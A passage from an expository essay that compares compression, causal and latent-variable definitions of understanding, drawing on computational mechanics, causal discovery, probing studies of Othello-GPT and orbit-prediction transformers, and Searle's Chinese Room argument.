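The redundancy condition above is the *deterministic* version. The *stochastic* version requires only that once we have seen one observable, we learn nothing more about the latent variable from the other. For example, suppose a mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples whenever the temperature is below 15 degrees, and only then. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. Whether the temperature is below 15 degrees is a deterministic natural latent, because you can work it out from either the mirror or your skin.

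Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that we can always make such a replacement with only a modest increase in the errors. If they are right, the stricter condition excludes little of importance. They announced a proof in 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They withdrew it after two other researchers found that one step could increase the errors without limit. The theorems about Alice and Bob don't depend on that proof.

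In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), those researchers report that they could neither repair the proof nor find a counterexample. In their numerical searches, the smallest total error of a deterministic latent was at most about 1.82 times that of a stochastic one.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026 with the help of AI systems and checked the proof by computer. The proof shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, which later work has reduced to 96. Even a factor of 96 gives only a weak bound for small observables. If X₁ and X₂ are single yes-or-no answers, a constant latent variable already has a total error of at most 1 bit, so the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.01 bits. The searches suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the result informative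 for errors of up to about half a bit.

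## How the three definitions relate

An agent that meets one of the three definitions doesn't necessarily meet the others, but several results show when meeting one leads to meeting another. The first case is an agent that only tries to predict.

### From prediction to latent variables

A guard sits in a room with one door and tosses a fair coin every minute. If it lands heads, she stays; if tails, she goes out and always comes back in the next minute. A log records a 1 for every minute in which the door opens and a 0 for every other minute. Part of it might read 0110011110.

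An agent that sees only the log can work out where the guard is by counting the 1s since the last 0. If the number is even, she is inside, and the door will open in the next minute with probability 1/2. If the number is odd, she is outside, and the door will certainly open.

*Computational mechanics*, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young began to develop in 1989, is a general way to find such variables. It groups two histories together if every possible future has the same probability after either one. The groups are the *causal states* of the process. The guard's log has two, "inside" and "outside". The current causal state and the next entry determine the next causal state, as *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) notes, so the agent can keep track of the guard without rereading the log.

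The agent could also remember other things. The table gives the average number of bits each kind of memory takes and the average number the agent then needs to encode each new entry.

| What the agent remembers | Memory (bits) | Bits per new entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.92 |
| The last entry | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The exact number of 1s since the last 0 | 2.92 | 0.67 |

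The last entry takes as much memory as the guard's location but is much less useful, because after a 1 she is equally likely to be inside or outside. The exact number takes two more bits and predicts no better.

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that this holds in general. No grouping of histories predicts better than the causal states, and any grouping that predicts equally well takes at least as much memory. If a group contained some histories that leave the guard inside and others that leave her outside, the agent would have to use an average of the two predictions, which is worse than using the right one each time. So in a grouping that predicts as well as possible, each group must lie within a single causal state. Such a grouping may split a causal state, as the exact number does, but this only uses more memory. Apart from relabelling and histories with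 probability zero, the causal states are the only grouping that predicts as well as possible with the least memory.

An agent that predicts the log as well as possible must store enough to determine where the guard is, but it could do this by storing the whole log. It must have exactly one state for "inside" and one for "outside" only if it also uses as little memory as possible. The best possible prediction therefore leads to a latent variable when we also require the agent to compress its memory.

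Shalizi and Crutchfield say that the ability to predict implies the ability to compress, but not vice versa. A code that covers every possible log does yield predictions, as in the horse race, but a short program that prints one finished log may be no help in predicting the next entry.

Causal states also differ from the latent variables we might hope for. They leave out anything that the past does not reveal or that makes no difference to the future. They also do not separate one variable from another. If we ran experiments on an object from the object world until we knew all its properties, we would end up in one of 27 causal states, but we could not tell from the definition that nine of these share a mass. *Tools for network dynamics* warns that systems with many irregularly connected parts may have a very large number of causal states.

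The guard's location is also a natural latent, because we can work it out from the future too, by counting the 1s before the next 0. Other causal states may not be natural latents, since only the past has to determine them.

### Why causal states may not be causal

Suppose a colleague opens the door while the guard stays inside. The log shows a 1, so an agent that counts 1s concludes that the guard has gone out and that the door will certainly open in the next minute, although the true probability is 1/2.

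A faulty automatic door could replace the guard in this example. It opens at random, and each random opening makes it open once more a minute later. The log has the same probabilities and the same two causal states as before. But if opening the door by hand also triggers the fault, the agent's prediction is now correct. We cannot tell from the causal states which of the two systems we have.

Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that they use causality "only in an extremely weak sense". They start from David Hume's idea that one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and replace "always" with a fixed probability. According to *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), causal states support conclusions about interventions only if we observe the whole system. Otherwise they are causal only in the economist Clive Granger's sense that they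 improve predictions.

A few experiments can be enough to derive causal groups from predictive ones. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) consider images that contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and an animal that may respond to them. The horizontal bar makes a response more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the response, but it appears whenever a hidden factor is present, and that factor also makes a response more likely. Suppose the factor is present half the time and the probabilities are as follows.

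| Bars in the image | Response if we only observe | Response if we choose the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

An agent needs four groups of images to predict the response but only two to influence it. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that in almost all such systems, we can form the causal groups by merging predictive ones. An agent that already predicts well therefore needs to test only one image from each of the four groups, instead of every possible image. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

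The exceptions occur when two probabilities happen to be exactly equal. If the second and third rows both had a probability of 0.4 in the first column, the predictor would group those images together, although only some of them contain the bar that matters. Such coincidences may be rare, but an agent with little data could make the same mistake if the two probabilities were merely close.

### From compression to causes

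Suppose Anna writes an essay, Ben copies passages from it, and Carla copies passages from Ben's. Anna's essay helps us describe Carla's, because they share some text. But once we have Ben's essay, Anna's is no further help, since everything Carla took from it came through Ben.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, turn this into a general principle. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, nothing except the object's own effects should help us to shorten its description. For n objects, this is equivalent to

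K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | causes of x₁) + … + K(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

up to a constant, where K(x | y) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x given y. This is the *algorithmic Markov condition*. Janzing and Schölkopf derive it from a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and some further input, and these inputs share no information with one another.

Janzing and Schölkopf then apply the idea to probabilities. Suppose X causes Y. A source produces values of X with probabilities P(X), and a mechanism turns each value into a value of Y with probabilities P(Y|X). If nothing has adjusted the source and the mechanism to each other, knowing one should not help us describe the other. The shortest description of all the probabilities should then consist of separate descriptions of P(X) and P(Y|X), an idea they credit to Lemeire and Dirkx. We could instead describe the same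 probabilities as P(Y) and P(X|Y), but both of these usually depend on the source and the mechanism, so the two descriptions would repeat information.

For example, suppose a switch is on half the time and, when on, raises the reading on a dial by a fixed amount, with some random noise. The distribution of readings has two humps. To describe the system in the reverse order, we start with this distribution and then give the probability that the switch is on for each reading. The curve of that probability crosses 50% midway between the humps, and the distance between the humps and their width determine how steep it is. Janzing and Schölkopf think such a match would be too much of a coincidence if the reading set the switch.

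The principle is hard to test directly because we can never determine the probabilities completely, as *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) notes. Practical methods use restricted codes instead. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) describes two MDL-based methods as among the best at finding the causal direction between two variables.

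### One city and ten cities

If X and Y can each be only 0 or 1, one set of probabilities contains no such coincidence. Let X be whether a person has a disease and Y whether a test is positive. The causal order takes three numbers: the share of people who are sick, and the probability of a positive result for sick and for healthy people. The reverse order also takes three: the share of positive results, and the probability of disease after a positive and after a negative result. At 5 bits per number, each order takes 15 bits, so they tie under the MDL rule, as "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" did before.

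Now suppose we have records from ten cities that use the same test, which is wrong 10% of the time, and only the share of sick people differs. The causal order needs ten shares and two numbers for the test, for a total of 12 numbers, or 60 bits. The reverse order needs three numbers for each city, or 30 numbers and 150 bits, because all three change with the share of sick people. For example, a positive result means a 90% chance of disease where half the people are sick, but only 50% where a tenth are. Both orders fit the data equally well, so we choose the causal one, which is 90 bits shorter. For n cities, the causal order needs n + 2 numbers and the reverse order needs 3n, so the causal order has no advantage when n = 1.

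The reverse order takes 150 bits if we write out every number separately. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that with the best possible codes for P(Y) and P(X|Y), it takes at most twice as many bits as the causal order, plus a constant, which would be about 120 bits here. A program could also store the 12 numbers of the causal order and calculate the 30 numbers of the reverse order from them, which would take little more than 60 bits. The causal order therefore compresses better only if we require a model to describe its parts separately.

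The result also depends on what differs between the cities.

| What differs | Numbers if disease comes first | Numbers if result comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The share of sick people | 12 | 30 |
| The accuracy of the test | 21 | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |
| The share of positive results that researchers choose to include | 30 | 12 |

The third row might apply if each city adjusted its test to how common the disease was there, because the source and the mechanism would no longer be independent. In the last row, compression gives the wrong answer. If researchers pick a different mix of positive and negative results in each city, the chance of disease after a positive result stays the same everywhere, so the shorter description is the one in which the test result causes the disease.

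We therefore need a reason to think that the differences come from a few separate changes in the causes and mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, under this assumption, the true causal graph has the fewest changing parts and can be identified given enough environments. In the first row of the table, only one part changes in the causal order, but both change in the reverse order.

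If we don't know what changed, we cannot prove that the shorter model is the true one. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, accept this and define a weaker notion, *algorithmic causality*, as a property of the program that compression selects. Such a program might store a single rule, that things on earth fall with an acceleration of 9.8 m/s², and use it for both an apple in Europe and an iron ball in Asia. People may well come to believe in some causes this way, without doing experiments. But the causal definition requires the agent's arrows to be right about interventions, which algorithmic causality does not guarantee.

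Data from several environments can also reveal a hidden cause. Suppose a hidden variable Z, also 0 or 1, causes both X and Y, and only the frequency of Z differs between the ten cities. A model with Z needs 14 numbers, ten for the frequencies of Z and two each for its effects on X and Y. A model with only X and Y needs 30, whichever of the two comes first. For a single city, the model with Z would be longer, with five numbers against three. For ten cities, the shortest description contains a latent variable and has the right causal arrows, so the same model is best under all three definitions.

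### What a causal model adds

An agent with a complete causal model can also predict, because observing is the case in which nobody intervenes. Going from prediction to a causal model requires little extra information if the agent knows the causal graph. Emadi proves that if the background variables are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs, the observed probabilities and the graph together determine the effects of interventions, with at most a constant number of extra bits. In the example of the disease and the test, the agent only has to know whether the disease causes the test result or the reverse. If hidden causes affect several observables at once, the graph may not be enough.

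A causal model need not be short or contain the right latent variables. In the object world, an agent's causal model could have an arrow from an object's number to the outcome of each experiment, and the agent could use the lookup table to predict those outcomes. It would correctly predict what happens if we replace object 14 with object 5, but not what happens if we change object 14 itself.

### Five cases

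| Case | Compression | Causal model | Latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table | No, because it is as long as the data | No, because it cannot say what would follow if an object changed | No, because nothing in it stands for what the cases share |
| A zip program | Only of the notation | No, because it has no model of what changes what | No, because it only tracks repeated strings |
| A perfect forecaster that knows only correlations | Yes, if its model is short | No, because it may be wrong about interventions | Partly, because its memory determines the causal states |
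| An agent that controls a system by trial and error | Only if it has found a rule that is shorter than a list of its trials | Partly, because it knows what some of its own actions do | Not necessarily, because it can link observations directly to actions |
| An agent with the right latent variables that never uses them | No, if we count only what it can produce | No, because it cannot work out any effects | Yes, unless the variables have to guide what it does |

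The three definitions give the same answer for the lookup table but different answers for the zip program. The difference is mostly about what "understanding" means, since everyone expects the same behaviour from the program. Little disagreement remains once we specify whether what is being understood is the text or its subject.

The disagreement about the forecaster is different, because the compression and causal definitions lead us to expect different behaviour. An agent that understands the test would not try to cure people by changing their results, but the forecaster's correlations do not rule this out. The agents' behaviour can differ even if nobody intervenes. In an eleventh city, an agent that stores the causal order has to learn one new number, while one that stores the reverse order has to learn three, so the first should adapt with fewer records. Queloz and Beckmann argue that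 we use the concept of understanding to find people who will remain competent in new conditions. If they are right, we have good reason to prefer the causal definition here.

The agent that learns by trial and error has evidence that the forecaster lacks. Kori and Russo explain that if an agent chose its actions at random, and tried each one in each kind of situation, what it learned counts as knowledge of interventions. But the agent may have stored only which action worked best. We can test this by changing its goal. An agent that has learned what each action does can turn a machine off after practising only how to turn it on, while one that has learned only which button to press has to start again. Whether we then say that it "partly" understood the machine depends on how we define "understand".

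Freeborn's definition requires an internal model that supports reliable predictions, so the agent that never uses its latent variables doesn't understand. Someone who counted the variables as understanding anyway would expect the same behaviour, as long as the agent never uses them. But it might start using them. If we gave an agent with an unused variable for mass the balance from the earlier example, it might need to weigh only three objects. In that case, the variable affected how fast the agent could learn even before it affected anything the agent did.

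## What tests on trained neural networks show

Neural networks are convenient to test because researchers can read and change every number inside them. When a network receives an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its *activations*, from the activations of earlier layers. Training adjusts the *weights*, the numbers that determine these computations. Most of the networks described here are *transformers*, the design used in current language models, and were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

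### Compressing sound with a model of text

Because prediction and compression are the same task, any language model can compress data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that had trained mainly on text. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

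These percentages leave out the size of the compressor. The MDL rule also counts the model, and Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Speech compressed with Chinchilla is smaller than with FLAC by about 14% of the original size, so Chinchilla would have to compress about 1,000 gigabytes of speech to make up for its own size. The experiment is good evidence that a network trained on text can find patterns in very different data. But the savings may come only from patterns in the sound wave, as they would with a zip program, and not from what the speakers said.

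In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared about 30 language models and found that their average scores on standard benchmarks rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text. This fits the compression definition, but larger models with more training tend to do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores.

Shani and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people sort words into categories such as birds and furniture. The models' categories broadly matched people's, but the models were worse at capturing which members people find typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models compressed more efficiently than people on a measure that weighs the length of a description against the meaning it loses. If people understand birds at least as well as these models do, then more efficient compression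 doesn't always mean more understanding. A defender of the compression definition could reply that people's categories have to serve purposes the measure leaves out, such as deciding what to do about a bird.

### A board the network never saw

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

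Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. The model received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or the board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model had not memorised the games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

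They then used *probes* to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A two-layer probe got the state of a square wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on an untrained network. But a *linear* probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) rather than as black or white, so every disc switches label each turn. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum can express this combination. Linear probes work very well with the "mine" and "yours"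 labels, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy on 1,000 games that the probe had not seen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. If a probe fails, the network may still have a latent variable that serves the same purpose.

### Reading a variable and using it

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the Othello result with a story about an animal that has only heard the moves of a game but starts to call out legal ones. Next to the animal are two sorts of seeds, arranged in a grid that shows the current position. The animal might use the seeds to choose its calls, or it might arrange them for some other reason and choose its calls in another way. To find out, we could move a seed and listen for a change in its calls.

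A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network in the object world receives an object's mass and charge and predicts how far the object stretches the spring. One of its layers might copy both values, so a probe could read the charge perfectly. But if the weight from the charge to the output is zero, changing the activation for charge doesn't affect the prediction, whereas changing the activation for mass from "light" to "heavy" makes the network predict a longer stretch.

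Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives two more reasons why a probe's score is hard to interpret. A powerful probe may compute the variable itself, and even a random network may preserve enough of the input for a probe to succeed. Garg therefore compares each score with a *floor*, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best score possible from the whole input:

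share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg probed a network that had to combine the results of several studies, to see whether it tracked the studies' overall precision. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the network still tracked the precision well, given the data it had.

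In a similar calculation for Othello-GPT, the ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board. With the score on an untrained network as the floor, the two-layer probe recovers about 94% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the linear probe for black and white recovers about 26%. Garg also rechecked four influential studies of this kind, including work on Othello, and found that some of their claims hold up while the input text largely explains others.

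None of this tests whether the network uses the board. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the list of moves the same and changed the activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc flipped. They repeated the change in every layer from a chosen layer onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore the old board from unedited activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that a network may build and use its model over several layers.

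After the edit, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Freeborn notes that this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was probably not recalling similar games. Shifting the activations along the simple directions found by linear probes has the same effect, which makes it less likely that a powerful probe had found a way to change the output that had little to do with the board. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports similar results for networks trained on chess.

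*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Othello-GPT therefore seems to meet the latent-variable definition for the board, including the requirement that the variable guide what the agent does. It's less clear that the network could use the board for anything else.

### Orbits without gravity

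In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planets' positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits (R² > 0.9999).

They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A simple method that was given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same few examples.

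In a larger test, the researchers trained the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

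A weakness of the larger test is that the force on a planet depends on its mass, which the network could not work out from the positions because a light planet and a heavier one can follow practically the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. Missing masses also don't explain the whole failure. In the first test, they rescaled the forces in each orbit, which made mass irrelevant, and the predictions were still poor. They also got a wrong formula in a version with two bodies of similar mass, whose orbits do carry information about the masses.

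The variety of formulas is weaker evidence. Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a program that searches for a formula to fit poor predictions might return a different one each time even if the network always worked the same way.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its predictions for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for two that lead to different boards.

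| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's. Training on Othello seems to have made the network worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found part of the reason by comparing boards that allow the same next moves. The trained network scored 0.46 on these, compared with 0.63 on boards that allow different moves. It had learned to predict legal moves, and it tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as equivalent.

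This is compatible with the success of linear probes, which only show that the board is available somewhere in the activations. When a network has to learn a new task from 100 examples, it may rely on other features that are more prominent. With more examples, the transformer trained on Othello learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. So a network can score low on the test with random labels and still have learned something useful about the board.

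### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure with gravity came from the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. At the start of training the network treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated, and it never fully learned their order. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a network can hardly calculate a force from distances it doesn't represent accurately.

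Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They varied how many past positions a network received, and used linear probes to look for the force and the size and shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
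| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A simple formula helps explain the first row. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that is given only two positions can use them for the first two terms, but it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that is given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

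The Keplerian network predicted better because fitting a curve to many points makes it less sensitive to small errors. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the model that seems to capture the process scores lower on the test. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in situations far from the training data, which would be the decisive test for the causal definition. In their simulations, gravity was equally strong in every solar system, so the networks didn't have to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

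Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they didn't directly test whether the network uses the force. Other researchers have run that kind of test on a transformer trained on an oscillating system, such as a weight on a spring. A standard formula, the matrix exponential, turns the system's current position and velocity into its later ones. According to the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, when the researchers edited the activations that encoded this matrix, the network's predictions changed just as the formula implies.

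Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, but was not told that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

Later tests let stronger models run experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann (2026) placed eleven leading models in simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. The models chose experiments, observed the results, and submitted both an explanation and a program that predicted motion. The best models passed half of the worlds but consistently failed in those where they had to uncover latent structure. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) didn't tell models that there was a law to find.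 The models left some anomalies uninvestigated and only partly identified the altered laws.

These tests come closer to the causal definition because the models could intervene, whereas the orbit network was given only observations. But they test whether a model can come to understand an unfamiliar world, not how well it understands the ordinary one. A model could fail them and still understand the ordinary world, just as most people who understand Newton's laws could not have discovered them.

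### Beliefs about hidden states

An agent that starts reading the security guard's log in the middle doesn't know whether she is inside. She is inside two thirds of the time, so the agent should begin with a probability of 2/3. If the first entry is a 1, the probability falls to 1/2, and if the next is also a 1, it returns to 2/3. It keeps alternating between these two values until a 0 appears, which shows that she is inside. These probabilities are the agent's *beliefs* about the hidden state.

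In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs about hidden states in transformers. They trained the networks on sequences from small artificial processes whose hidden states they knew. For a process with three hidden states, a belief is a set of three probabilities, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. The beliefs a perfect observer would hold while reading the sequence can form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the network's activations, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol.

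In another process, two beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The networks distinguished between these beliefs too, although the researchers had to examine several layers together to see it. The Othello networks, by contrast, tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as equivalent. The two tests measure different things, however. Shai and colleagues looked for information in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues looked at what a network relies on when it learns a new task.

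A network can also produce perfect outputs from disordered internal variables. Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting. The researchers trained the other to copy the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact, whereas such changes in the trained network mostly distorted the whole image. Freeborn reports the researchers' hypothesis that training towards a fixed objective can split an ability into redundant fragments and entangle them with other abilities.

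No test of the finished pictures could distinguish the two networks. The first is closer to understanding skulls on the latent-variable definition, because some of its weights correspond to features such as the mouth. It would probably also learn to draw a skull with an open mouth more easily than the second would. But the networks were tiny and each drew only one picture, so it is uncertain how far large networks have the same problem.

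### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn combines several of these requirements into a definition of *systematic understanding*. A system understands a property of its target to the extent that:

1. part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
2. this model tracks the property without memorising it;
3. bridge principles connect the terms of the model to the target;
4. the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

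In Othello, for example, one bridge principle is that each symbol the network receives stands for a particular square. Freeborn suggests two tests for the second condition. The system's predictions should stay correct when we change things that make no difference to the property, such as the background of a photograph. And the model's length should not grow in proportion to the number of training examples, as a lookup table's does. The fourth condition requires the system to derive the property itself, so a probe that researchers add later is evidence about the system but not part of its understanding.

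The definition doesn't require a causal model. Freeborn mentions that others could develop a stronger kind of understanding, causal understanding, which would require the model to be right about interventions.

Freeborn applies the conditions to four networks:

| Target | Training data | What the network got right |
|---|---|---|
| Surface of a torus (a ring doughnut) | 262,144 points in space, each with a number that is zero on the surface | The surface has exactly one hole |
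| Orbit of Mars | Some of Tycho Brahe's observations | Eccentricity of 0.096 and period of 687 days (modern values 0.093 and 687) |
| Addition modulo 113 | 60% of the 12,769 possible sums | Nearly all of the remaining sums |
| Othello | Lists of moves | The legal moves and the state of the board |

The torus result is less convincing than it looks. Nobody told the network about the hole, but a lookup table of the same 262,144 grid values would also pass, because the program that draws the surface needs only those values. The network differs from the table in having just 4,481 weights. It's also unclear whether the network meets the fourth condition, since a separate program counts the holes. Freeborn treats the program that draws the surface as part of the agent in one footnote and as a tool of the investigator in another. If it is only a tool, the network never derives the number of holes.

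For Mars, Freeborn compares two systems. One fits a curve directly to the planet's position in the sky at each date. The other assumes that planets move in ellipses around the Sun and only has to find the right ellipse. Only the second recovers the orbit's eccentricity, but it starts with much of what Kepler had to discover. Freeborn accepts that how much credit it deserves is debatable, and points out that Kepler did not search through every possible curve either.

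Addition modulo 113 is the clearest case. We add two numbers, divide by 113 and keep the remainder, so 110 + 5 gives 2. A network trained on some of these sums soon got nearly all its training sums right but failed on the others, much as a lookup table would. After much more training, its accuracy on the other sums suddenly rose to almost 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. An earlier analysis of a similar network found that it had learned to treat the numbers as positions on a circle and add them by turning through one angle and then the other, a method that works for every pair.

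### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn's *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is that neural networks often have real understanding, but usually in fragments, each reliable only in some cases. A network's variables may not match the natural ones, and it may have few reusable general principles. In an example Freeborn takes from Gary Marcus, a network was trained on a few even numbers to return whatever number it received. It succeeded on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

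Freeborn gives three reasons to expect fragments. Large networks are flexible enough to fit data in many disconnected ways. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find rules that work in many cases before it finds one that covers them all. Once the error is low, training usually puts little pressure on the network to reorganise.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they studied do arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each apply to some sums, rather than by memorising sums or learning the general rule. Vafa and colleagues cite a similar finding for an Othello network. This is compatible with the evidence that such a network uses an internal representation of the board, because it could work out the state of each square with many small rules and then use the result.

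The hypothesis would be easier to test if it said how common fragments are. Three of Freeborn's four networks are mostly successes, so they illustrate the exceptions better than the rule. Freeborn does say to expect unity when something pushes the network towards simplicity and it can learn a simple rule. In the addition example, the push came from *weight decay*, which penalises large weights. Without it, Freeborn says, the network keeps memorising indefinitely. The orbit experiments also fit this part of the hypothesis, because Liu and colleagues obtained a Newtonian network by limiting the input available to it.

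Piecemeal understanding doesn't clearly distinguish machines from people, since much human understanding is probably piecemeal too, as Freeborn notes. A physicist can catch a ball without using Newton's laws, but would probably miss it on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding and look for the mechanisms behind each. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different appearances of one thing, such as a name and a picture of the same person. It understands the state of the world if it tracks facts as they change, as Othello-GPT does with the board. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them, as a network trained on modular addition does. Freeborn's definition does not explicitly distinguish the last two kinds, since Othello-GPT and the modular addition network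 both meet its four conditions. Queloz and Beckmann's 2026 definition requires a mental model in every case.

Beckmann and Queloz also observe that language models rely on "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms", only some of which resemble understanding. This agrees with Freeborn's hypothesis, but it complicates the test for whether a network uses a variable. Suppose a network predicts the spring result from both an object's mass and a memorised table. If we edit the mass inside the network, the table may still produce the old answer, and we could wrongly conclude that the network never uses mass. An expected change in the output is therefore stronger evidence that a network uses a variable than no change is evidence that it doesn't.

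## Whether understanding also needs experience or the right history

All three definitions concern the structure of an agent's model and what the agent can do with it. Some philosophers think an agent could meet any such definition and still understand nothing.

### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People can tell he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's programs could answer questions of the same kind.

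The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that these programs understand nothing. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. He recognises the characters only by their shapes, and the rules tell him which ones to hand out in response to those he receives. The people outside call the writing they send in "stories" and "questions", and the writing he sends back "answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that any of them are about a hamburger.

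Searle's target is *strong AI*, the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument two premises:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

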